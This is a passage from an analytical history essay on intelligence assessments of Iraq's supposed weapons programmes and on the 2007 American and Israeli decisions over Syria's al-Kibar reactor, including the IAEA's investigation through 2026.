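Reports about one kind of weapon also removed doubts about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's fabricated reports of mobile germ factories then persuaded them that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

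Similarly, allied intelligence services exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so several could rely on the same informant and appear to confirm one another. The commission thought this partly explained why Western services seemed to agree. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, both for the existence of the weapons in 2002 and for the later defence that everyone had made the same mistake.

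### Political pressure

The analysts who wrote the American assessments all told the commission that political pressure had not changed their judgments. The CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. This is substantial evidence against the accusation that officials ordered analysts to find weapons, but weaker evidence against subtler influence, because people do not always know why they find a conclusion convincing.

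Some evidence pointed to subtler influence. Paul Pillar, then the national intelligence officer for the Middle East, described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war inevitable. Analysts leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face Iraqi weapons, but they did not tell readers of the estimate this. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre also said that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus.

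After the invasion, the centre resisted admitting its mistakes. One analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was "read the riot act" by his office director and later asked to leave. Another, who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons judgments, was also made to leave. An analyst told the commission that managers worried about how a retraction would look to the CIA's leaders and to officials "downtown". In an April 2004 survey, however, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, a smaller share than the 23% who said so across the CIA's analytical branch.

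The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was years older than the plan to invade, so political pressure probably did not create it. The pressure more likely discouraged analysts from questioning the belief and made their remaining doubts harder to express. The Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the nuclear judgment just before a war fits this explanation.

### Jervis's defence of the analysts

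The political scientist Robert Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts' main conclusion was wrong but plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden a nuclear programme, and it was hard to see why a ruler who had disarmed would put up with years of ruinous sanctions instead of satisfying the inspectors. Jervis thought better methods would have made the analysts less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. He also doubted that political pressure was the main cause, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed much the same thing.

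If Jervis is right, removing the excess certainty could still have changed the decision. In the example that introduced the decision rule, a government with a 90% chance of learning the truth by waiting should strike only if it is more than 77% sure that the weapons exist. It would strike at 95% and wait at 70%, though the weapons probably exist in both cases.

His defence is more convincing for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. The government's nuclear specialists had rejected the main technical evidence for a revived programme, and the State Department's analysts had found no compelling case that one existed. The Silberman-Robb commission accepted that nobody could fairly have expected the agencies to get everything right, but it thought they should have been "less wrong" because they could have discovered the weaknesses in their evidence at the time.

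Timing is another problem for his argument. The agencies' conclusion was plausible in October 2002 but less so by 7 March 2003, after inspectors had visited hundreds of sites and refuted the main nuclear claims. The agencies barely changed their judgments over that period.

Pillar objects to the focus on intelligence agencies and blames most so-called intelligence failures on bad leadership, an argument discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). In the October estimate, the agencies had judged that only an American invasion was likely to make Saddam use banned weapons on Americans or share them with terrorists. Pillar was defending agencies he had worked for, but he is right that the estimate was a weak argument for war even if all the weapons existed.

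### The cheater's dilemma

Jervis's defence depends partly on how strange Saddam's behaviour looked. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why a state that has disarmed may fail to show it. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal, but new admissions made an end to sanctions unlikely and continued denial kept the sanctions in place.

The trouble began in 1991, when Hussein Kamel decided to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew about Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq's weapons scientists had advised the government to declare everything, because inspectors were bound to discover such large programmes. Inspectors soon caught Iraq moving equipment. That October the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly resisting more to keep its future options open than to avoid exposing past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer considers this judgment sensible at the time, but found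 that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq gradually revealed more.

Each admission Iraq made proved that an earlier declaration had been false. When Iraq handed over its hidden documents after Kamel defected in 1995, inspectors trusted it less and asked for more. According to Kerr, the Survey Group found that Iraq had learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. Some of its secrets, such as weapons tests on political prisoners, were also incriminating in themselves. By 2002 a new confession could have strengthened the case for an invasion.

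Saddam may also have feared looking weak. The Survey Group thought he wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to project strength at home and abroad, especially towards Iran. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of how the United States put pressure on Iraq, gives more weight to Washington's inability to convince Baghdad that sanctions would ever end. Bluffing is a poor explanation for the final months before the invasion, when Iraq publicly insisted that it had no banned weapons and had told its commanders to cooperate completely with inspectors.

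Saddam's order to cooperate with inspectors was hard to enforce. Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers who spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that he really wanted them to cooperate. Some officials hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Staff who had dumped anthrax near a palace kept quiet because they feared their own government. An inspector who discovered such behaviour would naturally have blamed Saddam.

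Iraq's obstruction was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed, because a disarmed Iraq also had several reasons to obstruct. Iraq still bore some blame, because it had destroyed weapons and records in secret. Saddam later told his American interrogator that doing so without UN supervision had been a mistake.

### What the error cost

By 2009 the war had killed more than 100,000 Iraqis, nearly 4,500 US personnel and 179 British troops, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The Iraqi total is much less certain than the others. Three household surveys produced very different results: Burnham and colleagues (The Lancet, 2006), the Iraq Family Health Survey (Iraqi officials and the World Health Organization, 2008), and Hagopian and colleagues (PLOS Medicine, 2013).

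| Survey | Period | What it counted | Estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Family Health Survey | To June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000 to 223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | To July 2006 | Deaths above the prewar rate | 655,000 (393,000 to 943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | To June 2011 | Deaths above the prewar rate | 405,000 (48,000 to 751,000) |

Burnham's figure is the most disputed, partly because critics thought the survey oversampled dangerous streets. But even the lowest central estimate, which covers only violent deaths in roughly the first three years, is above 150,000.

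Estimates of the war's financial cost also depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2014 that Congress had approved about $815 billion for the war. Neta Crawford of the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria. Her total was about $2.9 trillion when it included veterans' care to 2050.

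Not all of this harm came from the intelligence error. The Iraq Inquiry also called Britain's planning for the occupation wholly inadequate, and some historians think the United States would have invaded even without the mistaken estimates. But the figures show how much *F*, the harm from attacking a state with no programme, depends on the method of attack. The raid on Osirak killed eleven people. An invasion to overthrow a government was likely to do far more harm than an air strike on one building, so it needed much stronger evidence.

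The error also made later warnings harder to believe. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the British dossier had left a "damaging legacy", which might make it harder to win support for policies based on inferences from intelligence. In August 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. The House then narrowly rejected military action against Syria over a chemical attack.

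### Changes to intelligence estimates

The Silberman-Robb commission (WMD Commission, 2005) made 74 recommendations. American agencies had already begun to change how they handled sources. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller source descriptions, partly so that analysts could tell whether several reports came from the same person. When a National Intelligence Estimate uses a report, the agency that collected it must now review whether the source is reliable. The agencies also began work on linking withdrawn reports to the notices withdrawing them, so that nobody would keep using reports from a known fabricator.

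From 2007, published estimates also explained what their likelihood terms and confidence levels meant, and the intelligence director's standards later gave each likelihood term a numerical range. Congress required the agencies to set up ways to test alternative explanations. The commission welcomed this but thought separate teams of critics would not be enough, because analysts also needed to test each piece of evidence against more than one explanation as they worked.

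In Britain, MI6 restored internal quality checks it had dropped in the 1990s, according to the Institute for Government's *Chilcot report system under strain*. Later governments returned to more formal ministerial meetings on national security.

These changes help leaders see how weak the evidence is, but leaders may not want to know. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in The Wilson Quarterly, presents Jervis's argument that presidents usually prefer confidence to an analyst's doubts, because they need intelligence to sell their policies to the public and need to believe those policies are right.

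## The American and Israeli decisions on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007

In April 2007, two years after the Silberman-Robb commission reported on the intelligence failure in Iraq, Israel showed the Bush administration photographs of a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building near the Euphrates. American and Israeli officials soon agreed that the building was a reactor and that it might start running within months. Bush declined to bomb it, saying that his intelligence agencies could not confirm a weapons programme. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, thought the reactor alone justified an attack, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September.

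### Photographs from a Syrian official's computer

By 2003, American agencies had judged that North Koreans were probably helping Syria with a nuclear project, but did not know what it was or where, according to FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session for reporters. In 2005 new reports pointed to eastern Syria, and satellite images showed a large building in a desert valley near al-Kibar. Analysts labelled it "enigmatic". Syria had disguised the building's shape with thin outer walls and a false roof, and it had no visible power lines or cooling system.

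Israel learned what was inside the al-Kibar building from a Syrian official's computer. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, reports that Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007 and copied about three dozen colour photographs of the building's interior from his computer. *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel in The National Interest, cites press reports of a different operation, in London in 2006, that produced hundreds of photographs.

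The pictures showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel and rows of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. The layout closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which had made the plutonium for that country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. No other country had built a reactor of this type in 35 years.

Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, took the photographs to Washington. He showed them to Vice President Dick Cheney, National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley and Hadley's deputy Elliott Abrams, and separately to CIA director Michael Hayden. In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, Abrams (2013) recalls that Dagan told them bluntly that all the Israeli policymakers who had seen the evidence agreed the reactor had to go. Abrams dates the meeting to mid-May, though most accounts put it in April.

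### How the CIA tested the evidence

Bush told his intelligence chiefs that the work had to be secret and that they had to be sure. These orders conflicted, because every extra expert who checked the evidence might leak it.

The CIA first checked the photographs for signs of forgery. Hayden recalls in Ynet's interview *Ex-CIA director* that his experts suspected someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture but judged the rest authentic. They built a computer model of the building from the photographs and compared it with satellite images. The windows, doors and holes in the walls matched, so the interior pictures came from the building at al-Kibar.

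Analysts then tried to explain the building as something else. It had none of the equipment a power station would need to deliver electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. They also considered whether it was a water treatment plant. In a speech reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Hayden said that the pipes Syria laid to the Euphrates in the spring of 2007 for a massive cooling system would have revealed the reactor even without Israel's help.

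Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes two further checks by people who had not worked on the case. An outside specialist who was not told the building's location identified it within days as a North Korean reactor. Hayden also told a team from the CIA's weapons centre, which had been slow to admit its mistakes about Iraq, to prove that the building was something else. The team spent a week considering whether it was connected to chemical weapons or rockets, or was a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad's. The alternative that best fitted the evidence was a fake nuclear reactor.

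The intelligence on al-Kibar was tested much more rigorously than the CIA's earlier claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes. The photographs were also better evidence than the aluminium tubes, which had a non-nuclear use. They showed a reactor vessel and fuelling tubes inside a disguised building, which hardly anyone would build except to make a reactor.

### Hayden's four judgments

Hayden presented his findings to Bush and his senior advisers in the White House residence on 17 June.

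| Judgment | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that match satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for about ten years | High | A decade of reports on visits, purchases and contacts |
| North Korea built this reactor | Medium | Its resemblance to Yongbyon, a cargo shipment, North Koreans in the region |
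| The reactor is part of a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no other part of a programme found |

To make a bomb, Syria would have needed not only the reactor but also uranium fuel, a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and a team to design and build the weapon. Neither American agencies nor Israel had found any of these other elements.

The intelligence officials at the 2008 briefing nevertheless said they had believed the reactor was for weapons, because they saw no other reason to build it. They explained that "low" confidence described how little direct evidence they had and did not mean they were less sure. This shows the difference between likelihood and confidence. Syria's purpose seemed very likely to be military, but analysts had reached that view by ruling out alternatives, an argument that fails if they overlooked one.

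The most serious alternative explanation was that the reactor was for North Korea, which had pledged to shut down Yongbyon and might have wanted a secret replacement. Hayden said his analysts worked hard on this idea before rejecting it. Riedel still thinks the missing reprocessing plant suggests that the reactor may have been meant to supply North Korea with plutonium, at least at first. If so, Syria might have had no weapons programme of its own, but the plutonium would still have been for bombs.

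The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the failure to find the other plants reassured anyone. American agencies had been looking at the reactor from above since about 2005 without recognising it, so they could easily have missed a reprocessing plant. Syria also didn't need one until it had spent fuel to process. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that the reactor was for weapons, but thought that even if it was, there was an 80% chance of finding no reprocessing plant, because Syria had hidden it or not yet built it. By the formula used earlier for searches in Iraq, finding none should have lowered the probability that the reactor was for weapons only to 88%.

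### The options in Washington

A small group under Hadley worked out the choices and kept its papers off government computers.

| Option | Who favoured it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| American air strike | Cheney | It could start another war while the United States was fighting two |
| Israeli air strike | Abrams, and Cheney as a second choice | Syria might retaliate against Israel |
| Exposure at the IAEA, with a demand to dismantle the reactor | Gates, Rice and Hadley | Assad could stall until the reactor was running |
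| Sabotage | Nobody | The CIA thought it unlikely to work |

Cheney argued that bombing the reactor would restore American credibility. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Bush had warned that he would hold it fully accountable for passing on nuclear material, and Cheney thought that ignoring a reactor in Syria would make the warning worthless. When Bush asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, nobody raised a hand. Abrams wanted Israel to bomb the reactor, partly to repair the reputation its army had lost in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia.

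Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told a colleague, half in jest, that each administration got one preemptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already fought one. He also wanted to stop Israel from attacking, and according to Abrams he urged Bush to risk the whole relationship with Israel to do so. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, wrote later that bombing on uncertain intelligence would have been "reckless". She had also lost faith in Israel's military judgment, and she was planning a Middle East peace conference and negotiating with North Korea about its nuclear programme.

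The advisers also disagreed about what Assad would do after an attack. CIA analysts expected war, because he had already suffered the humiliation of withdrawing his troops from Lebanon in 2005 and could not risk another. Dagan expected Assad to do nothing if the attackers kept quiet, since retaliating would expose a reactor that broke his treaty promises and that even his Russian allies did not know about.

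### Bush's refusal and the memory of Iraq

On 13 July Bush telephoned Olmert and said he had chosen diplomacy backed by the threat of force. By his own account, he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Hayden recalls that Bush had earlier summed up the evidence by saying the reactor was "not imminent danger". Bush had argued in his 2002 strategy for loosening the requirement that a threat be imminent.

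Iraq affected the decision in at least two ways. Bush expected the low-confidence judgment to leak, and Abrams accepts that critics would then have attacked Bush for bombing a second country on doubtful intelligence. Riedel concludes that Bush's record on Iraq left him with no military option once the agencies had said "low confidence". Cheney also blamed the intelligence failure on Iraq for his colleagues' reluctance. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had also left officials unwilling to risk a third, and Zenko thinks this mattered more to Bush than the intelligence did.

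The evidence explains only part of the debate. Gates and Rice also opposed an Israeli strike, which would not have required Bush to defend American intelligence in public. If they expected an attack to start a regional war, they had reason to oppose it however certain they were about the weapons programme.

The missing evidence also affected what Bush's advisers were willing to do more than how they saw the reactor. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), former officials who had taken part, recall that the president's advisers had few doubts about its purpose. An official who relied only on the intelligence agencies' stated confidence would have been misled in both 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and were wrong, while in 2007 they had low confidence in a judgment about the reactor's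 purpose that nearly all the advisers believed.

### Where the participants disagree

In September 2011 the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had stressed the low-confidence finding to discourage an attack, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden denied this. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), he wrote that he had told Bush that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. *Correcting the Rewritten Record*, a later Washington Examiner article, said that his account "does not add up".

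The 2008 transcript supports Hayden's account of what he told the president. In it, an intelligence official says Bush received four conclusions, including that the reactor was meant to supply a weapons programme. Jeffrey Lewis thinks Hayden was one of the unnamed officials in the transcript, so it may not be independent testimony, but it predates the dispute by three years. Abrams and his co-authors also remember Hayden tying the reactor to weapons. None of this shows what Hayden hoped to achieve by stressing the low confidence about weapons. Cheney's memoir, as Riedel summarises it, mentions the high confidence that the building was a reactor but leaves out the low confidence about weapons.

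Accounts of the July call differ as well. Bush wrote that Olmert began by asking him to "bomb the compound". Abrams, who listened to the call in the Oval Office, does not remember that request. Riedel places it in the spring, so Bush and Abrams may be describing different conversations. In Riedel's summary of Bush's memoir, Olmert calls the American plan "very disturbing" and ends the conversation. Abrams recalls that Olmert also said Israel would act if the United States did not.

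Abrams's version fits better with what followed. In *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of a book by the Israeli journalist Yaakov Katz, Doran writes that Bush replied, "We will not get in your way." Bush then told his advisers to drop the diplomatic plan and stay silent. He knew Israel intended to attack and did nothing to stop it. American officials later insisted that Israel had neither asked for a green light nor received one, which may be literally true.

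### Olmert's reasoning

Olmert had the same facts as Bush. When they met in Washington on 19 June, Bush explained that Hayden could not find the weapons team. According to Katz's *Book excerpt*, Olmert replied that the team might be hidden inside Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Center, and that the nuclear programme threatened Israel's survival even if the team did not exist. He said Syria would not need a missile warhead because it could drop a bomb from an aircraft, as the United States had done over Japan. If 35 Syrian planes took off together and two carried nuclear bombs, he said, they would be over Israel within a minute, and some might get through.

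The argument about aircraft showed that Syria could use a crude bomb, not that it was building one. Olmert did not think he needed to prove that it was, because under the Begin doctrine it was enough that an enemy was about to have a secret reactor well suited to making plutonium. Bush wanted evidence of a whole weapons programme. Olmert also put *M*, the harm in the decision rule from letting a real programme go ahead, much higher than Bush did, because Syrian aircraft could easily reach Israel but not the United States.

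Olmert's evidence was stronger than Begin's had been in 1981. Osirak was a declared reactor under inspection, whereas Syria had hidden al-Kibar from the IAEA, and nobody could suggest a convincing civilian use for it.

Olmert still had to persuade his own government. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, wanted more time to prepare the army for Syrian retaliation. Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for an official report on the 2006 war, which might force Olmert from office and let Barak lead the attack. Barak told Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and showed little interest in the details. An earlier report on the war had helped push Olmert's approval rating down to 3%, so he had a political reason to act soon, as Begin had before the 1981 election.

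### How much time was left

The deadline was again the reactor's start-up. Once the reactor had been running, bombing it could have contaminated the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq. When Israel revealed the project that spring, American officials thought the reactor was a few months from running. After Syria finished the visible parts of the cooling system in early August, American analysts judged that the reactor could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

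According to JTA, Hayden told reporters in April 2008 that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation.

Barak disputed even the need to attack before the reactor started up. He told the security cabinet, the ministers who decide on war, that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river. Olmert argued against him at length. If Barak was right, Israel could have watched the reactor for longer, but only by accepting some risk to people downstream.

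Syria's shortage of fuel also made the deadline less certain. Riedel notes that Syria did not have enough to start the reactor and would have had to get more from abroad, presumably from North Korea. American officials treated the shortage as a reason for low confidence about weapons, but they still assumed that Syria could start the reactor at any moment. This was a sensible precaution because they might have missed a fuel delivery, though they might also have missed a reprocessing plant.

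In the end, the risk of a leak seems to have determined when Israel struck. Abrams says that Israel acted when news of the reactor was about to get out. If Assad had learned that Israel knew about the reactor, he could have put civilians or nuclear fuel at the site. The time available for a strike therefore depended on secrecy as well as on construction, and it could have run out without warning.

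### The strike and the silence

The security cabinet voted for the attack on 5 September, with one minister abstaining. Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, then approved it for that night. Four F-15s and four F-16s flew along the Syrian-Turkish border, jammed Syria's air defences and dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor shortly before 1 a.m. Israel lost no aircraft. Makovsky reports that the attack killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

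The Israelis wanted to leave Assad what their security officials called a "zone of denial". Military psychologists who had studied him advised that he might not retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. Israel therefore chose a small raid, claimed no credit and asked Egypt and Jordan to say nothing. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice argued for silence to protect the talks with North Korea, and Bush agreed with her.

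Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions in deserted areas. Its missile forces went on high alert, but Assad did not retaliate. Hayden later conceded that Dagan had judged Assad correctly and that the CIA's analysts had been wrong. Assad had also stayed out of the 2006 war, so he might have held back even without the American and Israeli silence. Indirect peace talks between Syria and Israel began in February 2008. American officials published their evidence that April, but Israel did not publicly take responsibility until March 2018.

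### Whether diplomacy could have worked

Bush planned to reveal the reactor at the IAEA, demand that Syria stop work and admit inspectors, and go to the Security Council if it refused. A refusal would have given him the public justification for force that the intelligence had not. The plan would have put the burden of proof on Syria, much as Resolution 1441 had put it on Iraq in 2002. But Iraq had to account for weapons it had destroyed years earlier, whereas Syria could have started by letting inspectors into one building.

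Abrams thought the plan "faintly ridiculous". He expected Russia to protect Syria at the UN and Assad to put a kindergarten beside the reactor, which would have ruled out a later attack. Hayden expected endless delays. After the strike, Syria cleared the site, let inspectors visit it for one day in June 2008 and refused them access to three other suspected sites. This supports the prediction that Assad would have obstructed inspectors, but he had less reason to cooperate by then because the reactor was gone and he faced no ultimatum.

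The main danger of diplomacy was that Assad would load the fuel while diplomats argued. If he had demolished the reactor to hide the evidence, diplomacy would have achieved its purpose. A better version of the plan, which Hayden says the intelligence agencies recommended, would have given Syria only days or weeks to dismantle the reactor before an American attack. Assad might have given in, or he might have taken some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage. Bush would have had to convince Assad that the threat was real, even though most of Bush's advisers opposed an attack. He also needed Israel's consent to publish its photographs, which Dagan would not give.

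Supporters of the strike later added an argument that nobody had made in 2007. As Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel’s 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) points out, the site lay in what became the heartland of Islamic State. If the reactor had survived, the group might have captured it along with radioactive fuel.

The danger was real, but it is easy to exaggerate. Fighters who seized the reactor could not have made a bomb without separating the plutonium and designing a weapon, although they might have spread radioactive material. Assad might also have defended a reactor more strongly than he defended empty desert, or moved the fuel before losing the site. Islamic State's later conquests are a good reason to be glad that the reactor was gone, but they do not show that bombing was necessary, because a successful ultimatum would also have kept it out of the group's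 hands.

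## Publishing and checking the evidence on al-Kibar from 2008 to 2026

The United States kept its evidence about al-Kibar secret for more than seven months after Israel bombed the building in September 2007. By the time officials published much of it on 24 April 2008, Syria had demolished and buried the ruins. The IAEA then spent 18 years trying to establish what had stood there. It got most of its answers in the summer of 2026 from the government that replaced Assad's.

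### Why officials waited and why they stopped waiting

At the April briefing, according to FAS, a senior administration official said that Washington had kept quiet mainly so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate. By spring the administration thought this risk had receded. It hoped the evidence would convince North Korea, which was negotiating over a declaration of its nuclear activities, that hiding its exports was pointless. It also hoped the evidence would lead other governments to put more pressure on Iran over enrichment and on Syria over its conduct in the region.

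Some members of Congress also wanted more of their colleagues briefed. The administration had briefed only 22 members in the autumn of 2007. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* recounts that two of them, both senior Republicans, argued in The Wall Street Journal that October that every member should hear the evidence. In *Statement by Chairman Reyes on Destruction of Syrian Nuclear Facility*, Reyes (2008), the Democratic chairman of the House intelligence committee, said he had spent eight months pressing for a briefing of his full committee.

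### The briefing of 24 April 2008

The officials showed reporters a CIA video that set photographs from inside the building beside pictures of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. Another photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant standing in Syria next to the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. The officials would not say who had taken the pictures or how the United States had got them.

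The video also contained evidence that had not existed before the strike. On 10 October 2007 Syria blew up the remains of the building. The explosion stripped away the light outer walls and exposed heavy concrete structures, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers. The CIA's computer model had placed these structures in the same positions before they were visible from above, so their exposure tested whether the photographs behind the model were genuine.

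Neither the video nor the officials' opening remarks mentioned the low confidence level about weapons. The video's narrator said that the reactor could have made plutonium for weapons and that Syria's cover-up was "inconsistent with peaceful nuclear intentions". The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said the administration had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Officials disclosed the confidence levels that Bush had received in 2007 only after a reporter asked about the missing reprocessing plant and the source of the fuel. An intelligence official said that separating evidence from assessment was one of the "lessons learned" from previous experience.

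The table compares the briefing with Powell's speech to the Security Council.

| | Powell, February 2003 | Al-Kibar briefing, April 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Six weeks before the invasion | More than seven months after the strike |
| Doubt | Stated informants' reports as fact and left out dissents | Disclosed low confidence about weapons, when asked |
| Purpose | To win support for a war | To inform Congress and press North Korea, Iran and Syria |
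| Outside checks | Inspectors in Iraq tested several claims within weeks | The building was gone and Syria controlled the site |

The 2008 officials were more honest about doubt than Powell, but they also risked less by admitting it. Powell might have lost votes in the Council by admitting that his analysts disagreed. In 2008 nobody was seeking permission for an attack, so officials could admit that the evidence about weapons was thin without ruling out any action. Their candour is only weak evidence that officials would be as open before an attack.

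Powell's claims were also easier to check, and some soon failed those checks. The claim that al-Kibar was a reactor was much better supported, but outsiders had to rely largely on photographs they could not trace. Syria took advantage of this. According to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, Syria answered the American allegations by pointing to Washington's earlier claims about Iraq's weapons.

### Who destroyed the evidence

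The United States gave its information to the IAEA on the day of the briefing. In October 2007 the agency had said that it knew nothing of an undeclared Syrian facility and had asked governments to share any information they had. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, complained on 25 April that the United States and Israel had not told the agency in time for it to establish the facts. He also said that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification".

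The IAEA had tried to buy commercial satellite images of the site from just after the bombing, but none were available. ElBaradei also complained about this that November, calling it "regrettable and indeed baffling", according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*.

The Israeli strike wrecked the building, but Syria did most of the damage to the evidence. It removed equipment at night or under tarpaulins, demolished the remains about five weeks after the bombing, and had covered the site with earth by late October. Washington and Israel stayed silent to keep Assad from retaliating, which also gave him time to clear the site. If either had told the IAEA what the building was, the agency could have demanded access before the demolition. Assad would very probably have refused, but his refusal would have been on record while the reactor vessel was still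 standing.

An inspection before the strike would have been even more useful. But as Spector and Cohen explain in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, Israel had reason to fear that asking for one would expose its intelligence and let Syria stall. As a result, no neutral body saw the reactor intact.

Few governments seemed to mind the attack on al-Kibar. The Security Council had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid within two weeks, but it never debated this one. No Arab government commented, and North Korea was the only state to condemn the strike strongly. Spector and Cohen attribute the muted response partly to Syria's isolation and partly to the fact that Syria had hidden its reactor, while Iraq had declared Osirak. Many governments also had little information at first. But they stayed silent after the April briefing, when they knew what Israel had hit and that American agencies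 had low confidence about its purpose.

### Uranium particles and the finding of 2011

IAEA inspectors reached al-Kibar on 23 June 2008. By then Syria had pushed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Some of the samples the inspectors took of soil and other material contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. "That kind of material should not be there," a senior UN official said in a briefing quoted by the Arms Control Association. The official added that the particles were extremely small, which made it harder to tell what the uranium had been for.

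Syria said the uranium particles had come from the Israeli missiles. According to NTI, the IAEA considered this unlikely because of the particles' characteristics. Syria also said the building had been a conventional military site not covered by its safeguards agreement. The agency replied that the agreement did not exempt a site from inspection merely because it was military. Syria said its purchases of graphite, which slows neutrons in this type of reactor, were for civilian use. It refused further visits and in August 2009 stopped answering the agency's letters about the site.

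In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It cited the building's dimensions, the water-pumping system, the uranium particles and the inconsistencies in Syria's account. The finding was only partly independent of American and Israeli intelligence, because the agency also used the photographs taken on the ground. The agency had collected the particles itself, but they could not have identified a reactor on their own.

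On 9 June 2011 the agency's Board of Governors found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011), the Board also noted the director general's regret that force was used before the agency could establish the facts. The Council took no action. By then Syria was sliding into civil war, and Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar from 2015 to 2017.

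Israel publicly acknowledged the strike on 21 March 2018 (IAEA 2025, footnote). Hardly anyone had doubted that Israel was responsible, and the acknowledgement added little to the case that the building was a reactor, since Israel was repeating its own intelligence.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The first new physical evidence came in 2024, shortly before Assad's fall, when his government let inspectors take samples at three places with suspected links to the reactor. Samples from one place contained many particles of processed natural uranium. According to the Associated Press's *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*, some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel.

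Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency in writing that it had found nuclear material left by the old government. Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's director general, visited the hiding place in August. Inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

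The hidden store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Earlier that month, American officials had told reporters that the material was yellowcake (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The difference matters because yellowcake is a raw material with many uses, while finished metal rods are fuel for a particular kind of reactor. Grossi's team also saw large quantities of graphite at another location (Axios, 2026, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*).

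Syrian workers at al-Kibar dug up the buried cooling system while inspectors monitored the work. In a confidential report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA said the system was consistent with that of a nuclear reactor. It listed three facilities that Assad's government should have declared: the reactor, a plant in Syria that had made its fuel, and the fuel store. Murphy wrote in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) that the report confirmed the building was a reactor under construction. A week later, in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026), Murphy wrote that the report confirmed only that this was "very likely". Murphy's first account fits better with the list of facilities and with Grossi's statement on 7 September that the reactor was "almost completed".

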